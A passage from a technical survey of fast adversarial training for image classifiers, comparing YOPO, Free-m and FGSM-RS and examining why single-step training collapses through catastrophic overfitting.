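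| PGD-3 | 88.2 | 32.5 | 90.1 | 39.2 | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 86.6 | 37.8 | 89.7 | 43.9 | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 87.3 | 47.0 | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | – | – | 86.3 | 47.0 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 82.1 | 38.2 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 84.0 | 44.7 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was slightly more robust than PGD-10 on the wide network and trained 5.7 times as fast. The shorter training schedule contributed more to this speedup than the faster attack did. Zhang and colleagues trained the YOPO networks for 40 epochs and the PGD networks for 105, a factor of 2.6. An epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 26 with PGD-10, a factor of 2.2, as expected from 5 passes against 11.

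"You Only Propagate Once" lists faster convergence as one of YOPO's advantages but reports no 40-epoch PGD run. Wong and colleagues' 10-epoch PGD-7 runs show that short schedules can work without YOPO. PGD's long schedule may even have lowered its robust accuracy, as it may have in the comparison with Free-8.

PGD-5 and YOPO-5-3 require about the same computation per epoch, yet YOPO was 6.9 points more robust on the 18-layer network. The two runs differed in learning rate, number of epochs, use of intermediate weight gradients and probably effective step size, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these mattered. The NeurIPS meta-review of *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) called the paper "somewhat borderline", praising the ideas from control theory but finding the experimental evaluation somewhat weak.

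The experiment with the TRADES objective isolates the reduction in training time better, because all runs lasted 105 epochs. YOPO used only the final perturbation for the weight update, since accumulating gradients had not helped. On the 18-layer network, TRADES with a ten-step attack took 633 minutes and reached 86.1% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy. With YOPO-3-4 as the attack, it took 259 minutes and reached 87.8% and 46.1%. YOPO-2-5 took 218 minutes, but robust accuracy fell to 42.5%.

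These times are consistent with the number of full passes. A TRADES update takes about two passes, one for the clean images and one for the attacked images, which brings the totals to roughly 12, 5 and 4. With YOPO-3-4, using fewer full passes cut training time by a factor of about 2.4, without a shorter schedule.

### YOPO and Free-m

Zhang and colleagues described Free-m as "essentially YOPO-m-1", meaning YOPO with a single perturbation update per pass. The main difference they noted is that Free-m updates the weights after every pass, while YOPO updates them only after it has finished with the minibatch. They preferred the later update because momentum carries part of each weight update into the next. In their view, momentum that builds up over several attacked versions of the same images causes serious overfitting. YOPO also computes the whole attack against a single set of weights, so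 it avoids the lag in Free-m.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that YOPO matched Free-m's performance in about two thirds of the GPU time. In their table, YOPO took 476 minutes and reached 48.0% robust accuracy, while Free-m took 667 minutes and reached 47.0%. The number of passes does not obviously explain the time saved, because forty epochs of YOPO-5-3 come to 200 passes per image, the same as Free-8 on its standard schedule. If they kept that schedule when they ran the released Free-m code, the difference in time reflects the software or the minibatch size more than the algorithm.

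Shafahi and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that YOPO's best result came from a larger network and minibatches of 256 images, both of which increase robustness. With the same network and minibatch size, Free-10 reached 48.03% under PGD-20, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3. This gap of 0.05 points is smaller than the variation between Free-m runs, so the two methods were equally robust on this test. Network size also complicates the comparison under AutoAttack, where a published YOPO network scored 44.8%, about 3 points more than the smaller Free-m network.

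### Why single-step methods overtook it

Within a year, single-step training from a random start (FGSM-RS) achieved similar robustness with two passes per minibatch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared its 45.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 44.7% for YOPO-5-3 and 38.2% for YOPO-3-5. The YOPO figures match those Zhang and colleagues had published for their 18-layer network under PGD-20. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested FGSM-RS against a stronger attack, with 50 steps and 10 restarts, so its small lead probably understates its advantage.

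Later researchers retrained YOPO on short schedules, and it did much worse than in the original paper. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably Fast Adversarial Training via Latent Adversarial Perturbation*, used a wide 28-layer network and cyclic learning rates on CIFAR-10. YOPO-5-3 was the fastest method they tested, at 62.5 minutes, but scored only 32.8% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 3.7 points between runs. Free-8 scored 41.0% in 119 minutes and PGD-7 scored 48.7% in 383. YOPO needs more passes per minibatch than FGSM training but finished sooner, so it must have run for far fewer epochs. Too little training may therefore explain part of its poor result.

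*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compared YOPO with other fast methods at more similar training times. On an 18-layer network, YOPO scored 33.2% under AutoAttack after 0.28 hours of training, while FGSM-RS scored 43.0% after 0.22 hours. On ImageNet at 2/255, a 50-layer network trained for about 110 hours reached 29.6% with YOPO, 40.8% with Free-m and 43.6% with FGSM-RS. YOPO did better than FGSM-RS on a wide CIFAR-10 network, scoring 40.2% while FGSM-RS overfitted catastrophically and ended at 0%. Park and Lee saw the same failure in FGSM-RS. Free-m was still more robust than YOPO on these wide networks, by about 1 point in Huang and colleagues' study and 8 points in Park and Lee's.

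*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation (2022)* describes a general move from multi-step "free" methods to single-step training, and notes that minibatch replay often requires many more training steps. YOPO has a related drawback. Its extra perturbation updates take little compute because they reuse a frozen gradient, but each new value of p still requires a full pass, and YOPO-5-3 makes only one weight update for every five passes, while FGSM-RS makes one for every two.

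The natural way to reduce YOPO's computation is to lower m to 1, but Zhang and colleagues' published experiments went no lower than m = 2. With a linear first layer, YOPO-1-5 is the same as FGSM-RS with a step of 10/255, because it starts from a random point, computes one gradient and moves five times by 2/255 in the same direction.

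## Taking one attack step from a random start

Networks trained with Free-m resist PGD, while networks trained with plain FGSM do not. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to Free-m starting its attack on each new minibatch from a non-zero perturbation. If starting from random noise worked just as well, a trainer could drop minibatch replay and use a new minibatch for every weight update. This idea led to single-step training from a random start, or FGSM-RS.

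### The algorithm

For each minibatch of images x with labels y, FGSM-RS carries out three operations:

$$\eta \sim \text{Uniform}\big([-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^d\big)$$

$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big)\Big),\qquad \alpha = 1.25\,\epsilon$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

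The first line draws separate noise for each of the d pixel values in an image. The second computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes one sign step of size α and clips the result to the budget. The third updates the weights on the attacked images with learning rate τ. The method then discards δ and draws new noise for the next minibatch.

In Wong and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison, FGSM-RS ran for 30 epochs of two passes each, or 60 passes per image, while Free-8 ran for 96 passes per image. FGSM-RS used fewer passes but visited each image 30 times, compared with 12 for Free-8. It also avoids the lag in Free-m because it computes the whole attack on the current weights.

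The step size determines how many pixel values end at the edge of the budget. If the budget is 8/255 and the step is 10/255, a pixel value with a positive gradient ends 2 levels above the original when the noise lowered it by 8 levels. If the noise lowered it by 2 levels or less, or raised it, the value ends at the upper limit, after clipping if necessary. On average, five eighths of the values finish at the limit and the rest finish between 2 and 8 levels from the original, all in the direction of the gradient's sign. With a step of 8/255, only half finish at the limit. With a step of 16/255, all of them do, so the noise affects only the point at which the method computes the gradient.

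### What the start and the step size contribute

Wong and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using an 18-layer residual network and one consumer GPU. They attacked the trained networks with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and training time in minutes. The last row is PGD-7 with the same speed-ups, trained for 40 epochs instead of 30.

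| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | – | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

The first three rows confirm that a non-zero start was enough, at least for this network and budget. The longer step of 10/255 added another two points, so FGSM-RS matched the accelerated Free-8 run in just over half the time.

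Both failed runs had good clean accuracy, so a developer who checked only clean images would have missed the failure. The networks had been robust earlier in training but lost that robustness through catastrophic overfitting. When Wong and colleagues stopped the runs before the collapse, they got 38.9% robust accuracy for the zero start and 40.4% for the 16/255 step, but clean accuracy was only about 71%.

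They also varied the step size from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy rose steadily up to 10/255, but steps above 11/255 ended at 0%. The best step size is therefore very close to sizes that fail completely, which matters when the step has to be chosen again for a new dataset or network. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that FGSM-RS works only with specific step sizes and is sensitive to the network's architecture. In that paper's experiments, FGSM-RS often produced networks with obfuscated gradients and no robustness to attacks that do not use gradients.

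### How it differs from R+FGSM

Adding noise before an FGSM step was not new. Tramèr and colleagues had called their randomised one-step attack R+FGSM. With the budget split evenly between noise and gradient step, it is

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\cdot\operatorname{sign}(z),\qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

where z is Gaussian noise. Against Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network, the version that aims for the least likely class caused more errors (64.8%) than an iterative attack with two gradient steps (58.3%), so the gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction.

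Training with R+FGSM produced the MNIST network that scored only 18.0% under PGD-20. The noise in R+FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by exactly half the budget, while FGSM-RS draws its noise from the whole range. R+FGSM also takes a smaller gradient step, of half the budget. The two moves cancel when they go in opposite directions and add up to the full budget when they go in the same direction, so every pixel value changes by −ε, 0 or +ε.

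Wong and colleagues tested the two differences separately on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255. They trained ten networks for each combination:

| Noise | Step size | Robust accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.6 | 36.1 |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Uniform within ±0.30 | 0.15 | 72.9 | 10.4 |
| Uniform within ±0.30 | 0.30 | 86.2 | 0.8 |

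Uniform noise made the larger difference. A full-sized step did not help with the old noise, but with uniform noise it added 13 points and made the results much more consistent. In the first row, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so some R+FGSM networks must have been fairly robust while others had almost no robustness. The 2017 result, 18.0% for a single network, is well within that range.

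Wong and colleagues suspected that R+FGSM and plain FGSM fail because the network never trains on perturbations between 0 and ε. That cannot be the whole reason, because Free-m also uses only the values −ε, 0 and +ε, and it works at ε = 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later argued that the random start helps because it makes the perturbations smaller on average.

### Cyclic learning rates

Much of the method's speed came from techniques developed for ordinary, non-adversarial training. DAWNBench was a competition to train networks to a set accuracy as quickly and cheaply as possible, and its entries had cut training time to minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues borrowed two widely applicable techniques from the leading entries, a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic.

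The conventional schedule keeps the learning rate at about 0.1 until accuracy stops improving, divides it by ten, and repeats this two or three times. Much of the training time goes into waiting for accuracy to level off. In *Super-Convergence*, Smith and Topin (2017) replaced this schedule with a single cycle that raises the rate to a very high value and then lowers it. To find the highest usable rate, they ran a short test, increasing the rate from near zero until accuracy began to fall. For a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed high even at a rate of 3, about thirty times the usual value.

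With one cycle, that network reached 92.4% accuracy on clean images after 10,000 weight updates, while the conventional schedule peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000. The advantage was larger with 10,000 training images, where the cyclic schedule reached 80.6% and the conventional one 71.4%. The speedup was smaller for a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones. It needed 150 epochs with a cyclic rate to match the 92.7% it reached in 400 with a conventional one.

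Smith and Topin's explanation is that large steps act as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely. Other forms of regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights, should therefore be weaker when the steps are large. Smith and Topin also estimated the curvature of the loss from successive weight updates and found it low along the path of training. Low curvature makes long steps safer because the gradient changes little over each step.

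For adversarial training, Wong and colleagues raised the learning rate linearly over the first half of the epochs and lowered it linearly over the second half.

### Mixed-precision arithmetic

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers. Sixteen-bit numbers take half the memory, and GPUs that were new in 2017 could multiply them two to eight times as fast. But 16-bit numbers cover a much narrower range, and any value smaller than 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, becomes zero. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Narang, Diamos and colleagues showed how to use 16-bit numbers for most of the computation without losing accuracy.

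Mixed-precision training keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. Before each pass, the program makes a 16-bit copy, runs the network forwards and backwards with it, and applies the update to the master copy. Without the master copy, small updates would disappear. In a speech-recognition network, about 5% of the weight gradients were already too small for the 16-bit format. Even an update that the format can represent may have no effect when the weight is more than about 2,000 times as large, because the sum rounds back to the old weight.

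The second safeguard is to multiply the loss by a constant before the backward computation. By the chain rule, this scales every gradient by the same constant, which lifts small gradients into the representable range. The program divides the constant out before it updates the weights. One object-detection network diverged in training without this scaling but matched 32-bit accuracy with a factor of 8. Third, the GPU adds up long sums in 32 bits. With all three safeguards, a 50-layer residual network scored 76.0% on ImageNet, compared with 75.9% in full precision, and memory use roughly halved. Wong and colleagues found that they could omit loss scaling on CIFAR-10.

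Sixteen-bit arithmetic can make a network look more robust than it is, because small image gradients round to zero sooner than in 32 bits and can no longer guide the attack. For this reason, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained their networks with mixed precision but always attacked them in 32 bits.

### How much each acceleration saves

The PGD-7 timings show the effect of the two techniques without the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues measured 205 epochs of about 24 minutes each with the original code, and 40 epochs of about 1.7 minutes each with the accelerations. The number of epochs fell by a factor of 5 and the time per epoch by a factor of 14, but the accelerated run also used a different network and different software, so 16-bit arithmetic can account for only part of the drop in time per epoch. In their ImageNet timings, where they changed only the precision, mixed precision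 reduced training time by 26% for Free-m and 17% for FGSM-RS.

Replacing the seven attack steps of PGD-7 with one reduced the time per epoch from 105 seconds to 25, about the factor of 4 expected from making two passes instead of eight. The shorter schedule therefore saved at least as much as the single attack step, and the two savings multiply to a factor of 20 or more. Wong and colleagues did not report a 40-epoch run on the old schedule, so some of the reduction in epochs might have been possible without a cyclic learning rate.

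The accelerations benefit both FGSM-RS and PGD, so a fair comparison has to apply them to both. Besides saving time, the short schedule may make single-step training less likely to fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a cyclic schedule can work as a form of early stopping, ending training before catastrophic overfitting begins. Wong and colleagues also found that some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs make single-step training more likely to fail. The success of FGSM-RS over 30 epochs therefore does not guarantee that it would work over 200.

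### Exact verification on MNIST

Given the history of single-step training, a sceptic could suspect that FGSM-RS had only trained its networks to resist PGD in addition to FGSM, without making them robust to other attacks. More attack steps could not settle this, but for small networks robust accuracy can be computed exactly.

The method is mixed-integer linear programming. When the on/off state of every ReLU unit is fixed, the network is a linear function. The solver represents each unit's state with a variable that is 0 or 1 and searches the possible combinations, ruling out large groups at a time. For each test image, it either finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the predicted label or proves that none exists. Misleading gradients do not affect its result because it does not follow gradients.

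Wong and colleagues trained two copies of a small convolutional network on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, one with FGSM-RS and one with 40 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack at 0.1 | Exact at 0.1 | PGD attack at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| FGSM-RS | 99.2 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 88.8 |

The single-step FGSM-RS network's robustness was real at a budget of 0.1. The PGD attack overestimated it by only about 0.7 points, slightly less than it did for the PGD-trained network.

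This proof covers only a third of the budget used in training. At the full budget of 0.3, the solver could not finish in a reasonable time. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, on the released FGSM-RS network for MNIST at that budget, and accuracy fell from the reported 88.8% to 82.9%. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network fell only from 89.6% to 88.5%. The gap between single-step and multi-step training had grown from about one point to more than five, although the two networks in this second comparison had different architectures.

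Square Attack caused most of the extra errors. On its own, it reduced the FGSM-RS network's accuracy to 83.1%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 86.3%. This gap is a symptom of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' network had the same symptom to a lesser degree, with 88.6% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.6% under the best gradient-based attack.

MNIST is also an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similarly robust networks without any adversarial training. Photographs have no such shortcut, and networks for CIFAR-10 are too large for exact verification, so the evidence there has to come from attacks, and it is fairly reassuring. When Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD for 100 steps on the released CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was 45.9%, almost exactly the reported 46.1%. Square Attack alone left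 accuracy at 53.3%, well above what the gradient-based attacks left, so the symptom from MNIST was absent. AutoAttack lowered the score, but by about as much as it did for Mądry and colleagues' network.

### Is it as effective as PGD training?

Wong and colleagues described FGSM-RS as "as effective" as PGD training. That is close to true when FGSM-RS is compared with the network Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which had a reported accuracy of 45.8% under an attack weaker than AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies of the two networks differ by less than a percentage point. The FGSM-RS network was smaller and trained in minutes, taking about six minutes to pass 45% accuracy under PGD.

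The paper's own results do not support the claim when the PGD network is trained with the same accelerations. PGD-7 reached 50.7% accuracy under attack, 4.6 points more than FGSM-RS with the same architecture and attack. Training took 5.7 times as long, partly because it ran for ten more epochs. FGSM-RS was 1.4 points more accurate on clean images, so a small part of the difference may reflect the usual trade-off between accuracy on clean and attacked images.

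Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar gap when they trained both methods for 30 epochs. PGD-10 averaged 50.0% robust accuracy, 4.9 points more than FGSM-RS, and this difference was several times the variation between runs. PGD-2 closed two thirds of the gap with 50% more computation than FGSM-RS. Under AutoAttack, their FGSM-RS networks scored 42.8%, close to the released network's 43.2%.

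The results better support another of Wong and colleagues' conclusions, that a defender can train against a rough attack as long as the tests use a strong one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with one gradient step gives most of the robustness that ten steps give, but one step can fail at larger budgets and on other datasets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM-RS worked on CIFAR-10 up to a budget of 9/255 and ended at 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it ended at 0% in all five runs at 8/255, while PGD-2 reached 47.3% and PGD-10 reached 52.1%.

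## Why single-step training suddenly collapses

Catastrophic overfitting is hard to notice during training. Accuracy on clean images and under FGSM stays the same or improves, so only a multi-step attack shows that the network is no longer robust.

### One collapse, measured

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one FGSM training run of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and took all measurements on test images. The collapse came around epoch 23.

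| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, FGSM was almost as strong as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. After the collapse, the two attacks pushed images in almost unrelated directions, and FGSM images were no harder for the network than clean ones. Clean accuracy averaged 85.2% in the FGSM runs at this budget, compared with 86.7% on FGSM images. The network was then in effect training on easy images, so training could not restore its robustness.

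### Gradient alignment and why FGSM needs a nearly linear loss

Gradient alignment, the last row of the table, measures how far the loss is from being linear around an image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta\sim\text{Uniform}\big([-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d\big)$$

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a copy of the image with random noise added. If the loss is linear across the whole budget, the gradient is the same everywhere in it and the alignment is 1. An alignment near 0 means a little noise turns the gradient almost perpendicular to its original direction.

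FGSM depends on this property because it solves a simplified version of the inner problem. Write g for the gradient at the image and H for the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Then

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

FGSM maximizes the linear term and ignores the curvature term. The linear term grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε², so the linear approximation gets worse as ε grows. If the curvature term is negative and large enough, the FGSM step lowers the loss. *SORA* (Teymourian et al.) notes that such "abnormal" adversarial examples become more frequent when training collapses.

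FGSM also moves every pixel value by the full step, even where the gradient is almost zero and the move barely increases the linear term of the loss. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) argues that these tiny gradients make the collapse sudden by causing large weight updates late in training.

Networks start out nearly linear, which explains why FGSM training works at first. The 18-layer network had an alignment of 0.85 before training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any budget, provided the network has enough filters and the image has enough patches. At the small budgets common in practice, their bound is close to 1.

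*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that the curvature of the loss rises steeply in the first epochs, at almost the same rate under FGSM and PGD training. It then levels off under PGD training, but under FGSM training it explodes and ends 100 times as high. A multi-step attack such as PGD can presumably still find the harmful perturbations that appear as the loss becomes more curved, so the network keeps learning to resist them.

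After a collapse, a network is accurate on full-length FGSM perturbations but vulnerable to shorter ones in the same direction. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, scaled FGSM perturbations to different lengths. A robust network's accuracy falls as the perturbation grows, but a collapsed network's accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length and then rose. Huang and colleagues forced FGSM-RS to collapse by using a step of 14/255 and found the highest loss in the middle of the budget. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations also tended to stay further inside the budget than they do for a robust network.

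### What the random start contributes

Wong and colleagues attributed this pattern to plain FGSM training the network only on perturbations at the corners of the permitted region. The random start adds perturbations between the corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but moving each finished perturbation to a corner. Over five runs at 8/255, these networks reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 and 0% for FGSM. Training on corners is therefore safe if they are corners that raise the loss, which ten steps can find but one step may miss.

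Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Length here means Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A plain FGSM perturbation of d pixel values has length √d·ε, the most the budget allows. With a random start, some pixel values end up inside the budget, and the expected length satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\tfrac13\epsilon^2+\tfrac12\alpha^2-\tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 2\epsilon$$

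where α is the step size. The proof treats each pixel value separately. Suppose its gradient is positive. The value starts at a random point η between −ε and ε, moves up by α, and stops at ε if it would go beyond. Averaging the square of the final change over all starting points gives

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\left(\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon}u^2\,du+\int_{\epsilon}^{\epsilon+\alpha}\epsilon^2\,du\right)=\tfrac13\epsilon^2+\tfrac12\alpha^2-\tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}$$

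A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. Summing d such terms and taking the square root gives the bound, because the average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. For images, which have thousands of pixel values, the average length almost equals the bound.

With the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the expression under the root is (0.333 + 0.781 − 0.326)ε² = 0.789ε², which gives a length of 0.888ε after taking the root. At a budget of 8/255, the perturbation is as long as one that changes every pixel value by 7.1/255. With α = 2ε, the expression equals ε², so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation, and Wong and colleagues' run with that step size collapsed.

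A shorter perturbation helps because the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed this on real networks by setting some of the pixel changes to zero and leaving the others at 8/255. The largest pixel change stayed the same, but the error still depended strongly on the length. The error was also larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.

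If perturbation length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should match FGSM-RS. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the 45.6% for FGSM-RS and well above the 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. By the same formula, FGSM-RS at a budget of 9/255 produces perturbations equivalent to 8.0/255 per pixel value, the same as plain FGSM at 8/255, yet only plain FGSM collapses. Teymourian and colleagues raise a related objection using N-FGSM, a variant that adds more noise and does not clip the result to the budget. If the noise ranges up to twice the budget and the step is ε, its perturbations at 8/255 are equivalent to about 12/255 per pixel value, much longer than those of plain FGSM, and it still does well on CIFAR-10.

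Noise must therefore do something besides shorten the perturbation. It also varies the perturbations, which could protect a network when the attack takes only one step. The corner experiment does not rule this out, because it shows only that varied perturbations are unnecessary when the attack takes ten steps.

### The budgets at which training collapses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained models with each method on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. The table gives their robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

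| Training | Where it fails | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | works up to 6/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM-RS | works up to 9/255, fails at 10/255 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Free-8 | between 8/255 and 16/255 | 45.9 | 0.0 |
| PGD-2 | between 8/255 and 16/255 | 48.4 | 9.9 |
| PGD-10 | no collapse up to 16/255 | 50.0 | 33.2 |

The PGD-2 result at 16/255 has a standard deviation of 14.0 points, larger than the average, so some runs must have collapsed while others stayed robust. Near the point where training starts to collapse, it takes several runs to find out whether a setting is safe.

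PGD-2 fails at a budget of 16/255, which shows that a second step only raises the budget at which training collapses. Each of its steps is half the budget, or 8/255, the same length as the FGSM step that collapses at a budget of 8/255. PGD-10 used steps of 3.2/255 at the 16/255 budget and did not collapse. This suggests that the distance an attack travels on each gradient matters as well as the number of steps.

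These limits hold for one network, dataset and schedule. On SVHN, the methods were about equally robust only up to 4/255.

### A collapse caused by a single filter

Even a network with a single convolutional layer can collapse in this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with four 3 × 3 filters, using FGSM at 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6, with the same simultaneous drop in PGD accuracy and gradient alignment.

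The network has only four filters, so it is possible to inspect each one. One had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. After the collapse, its weights and the weights on its output grew much larger than those of the other three filters. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

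The mechanism involves the ReLU units that follow the filter. A unit passes on a gradient only when its input is positive. On a clean image, the Laplace filter's output is mostly negative, so most units are off. Adding a little noise turns nearly half of them on, and the gradient then comes from a different set of patches. If all patches have equal weight, the alignment for a single filter is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

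where A is the set of patches with active units on the clean image and B is the set on the noisy one. If 2 of 100 patches are active at first and 50 are active with noise, the alignment is at most 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2.

The experiment shows that the collapse does not require a deep network. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse, so it may involve many filters at once. The experiment also does not explain why training favours a filter that causes collapse, and three accounts from 2026 differ on the reason.

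### Overfitting to a fixed step size

Teymourian and colleagues argue that the network learns the exact size of the attack's step. They tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes, including steps in the reverse direction. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, and it extends Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that a smaller FGSM perturbation can lower accuracy more than a larger one.

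On this account, the loss should start to become nonlinear before robustness disappears. Teymourian and colleagues tested this with PertAlign, the cosine between the gradients at the attack's starting point and at the attacked image. In one FGSM run, both PertAlign and gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. The nonlinearity is therefore not merely a consequence of the collapse.

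A second prediction is that varying the size of the perturbation prevents the collapse. The success of N-FGSM supports this, but Teymourian and colleagues' test of their own method, which adapts the step to the curvature of the loss, supports it less well. On PathMNIST, a medical-image dataset on which single-step training collapses easily, the full method reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Accuracy was 45.4% without random variation in the step size, but only 17.2% without the rule for adapting the step. Choosing a suitable size mattered far more than varying it, although the random start may have supplied enough variety in every case.

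In the corner experiment, every perturbation had exactly the same length, yet training did not collapse. A fixed length therefore seems to risk collapse only when the attack cannot evaluate the model at the point its step reaches.

### A backdoor-like trigger

A backdoor attack plants a pattern, the trigger, in some training images so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the image's content. In an "unlearnable" dataset, every image carries such a pattern and keeps its true label, so a network trained on the dataset learns the patterns and fails on clean images. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that FGSM perturbations become weak triggers. The idea resembles label leaking, in which a network infers the label from the perturbation.

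Zhao and colleagues trained 18-layer networks with FGSM-RS at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a network that had not collapsed, but the groups overlapped completely after the collapse. They infer that the collapsed network contains a separate pathway that handles perturbations and dominates the gradient, while another pathway still recognises the image. This would explain how one network can score 80.8% on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

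To test for a trigger, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a penalty when new perturbations resembled it. FGSM-RS then finished with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of 0%. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalizing these outliers kept all three FGSM-RS runs stable, while an ordinary penalty on large weights did not. The single Laplace filter, whose weights grew far larger than the others', is consistent with this finding.

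If the collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should reverse it. Zhao and colleagues tested five variants of fine-tuning, each applied to collapsed networks for one epoch on clean images as training continued. For FGSM-RS, four variants kept all three runs stable, and the fifth failed in all three. But they caution that the collapse tends to return, because fine-tuning repairs the damage without removing its cause.

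The evidence for the trigger is less direct. If perturbations for different classes overlap completely, they should contain little information about the class. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. But they also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, which a consistent class pattern would not produce. The success of their penalty does not confirm the trigger either, because penalties unrelated to triggers also prevent the collapse. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented it with three different penalties on the input gradient, including their own, GradAlign.

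The 2022 work on discriminative non-robust features provides stronger support. These features are patterns that identify the class but that a small perturbation can erase. Adding them to the training images can cause a collapse, so access to a useful but fragile signal can make a network collapse, whether or not that signal amounts to a trigger.

### Weight drift

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, saving both the current weights and their moving average every 100 batches. Across three runs, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21.

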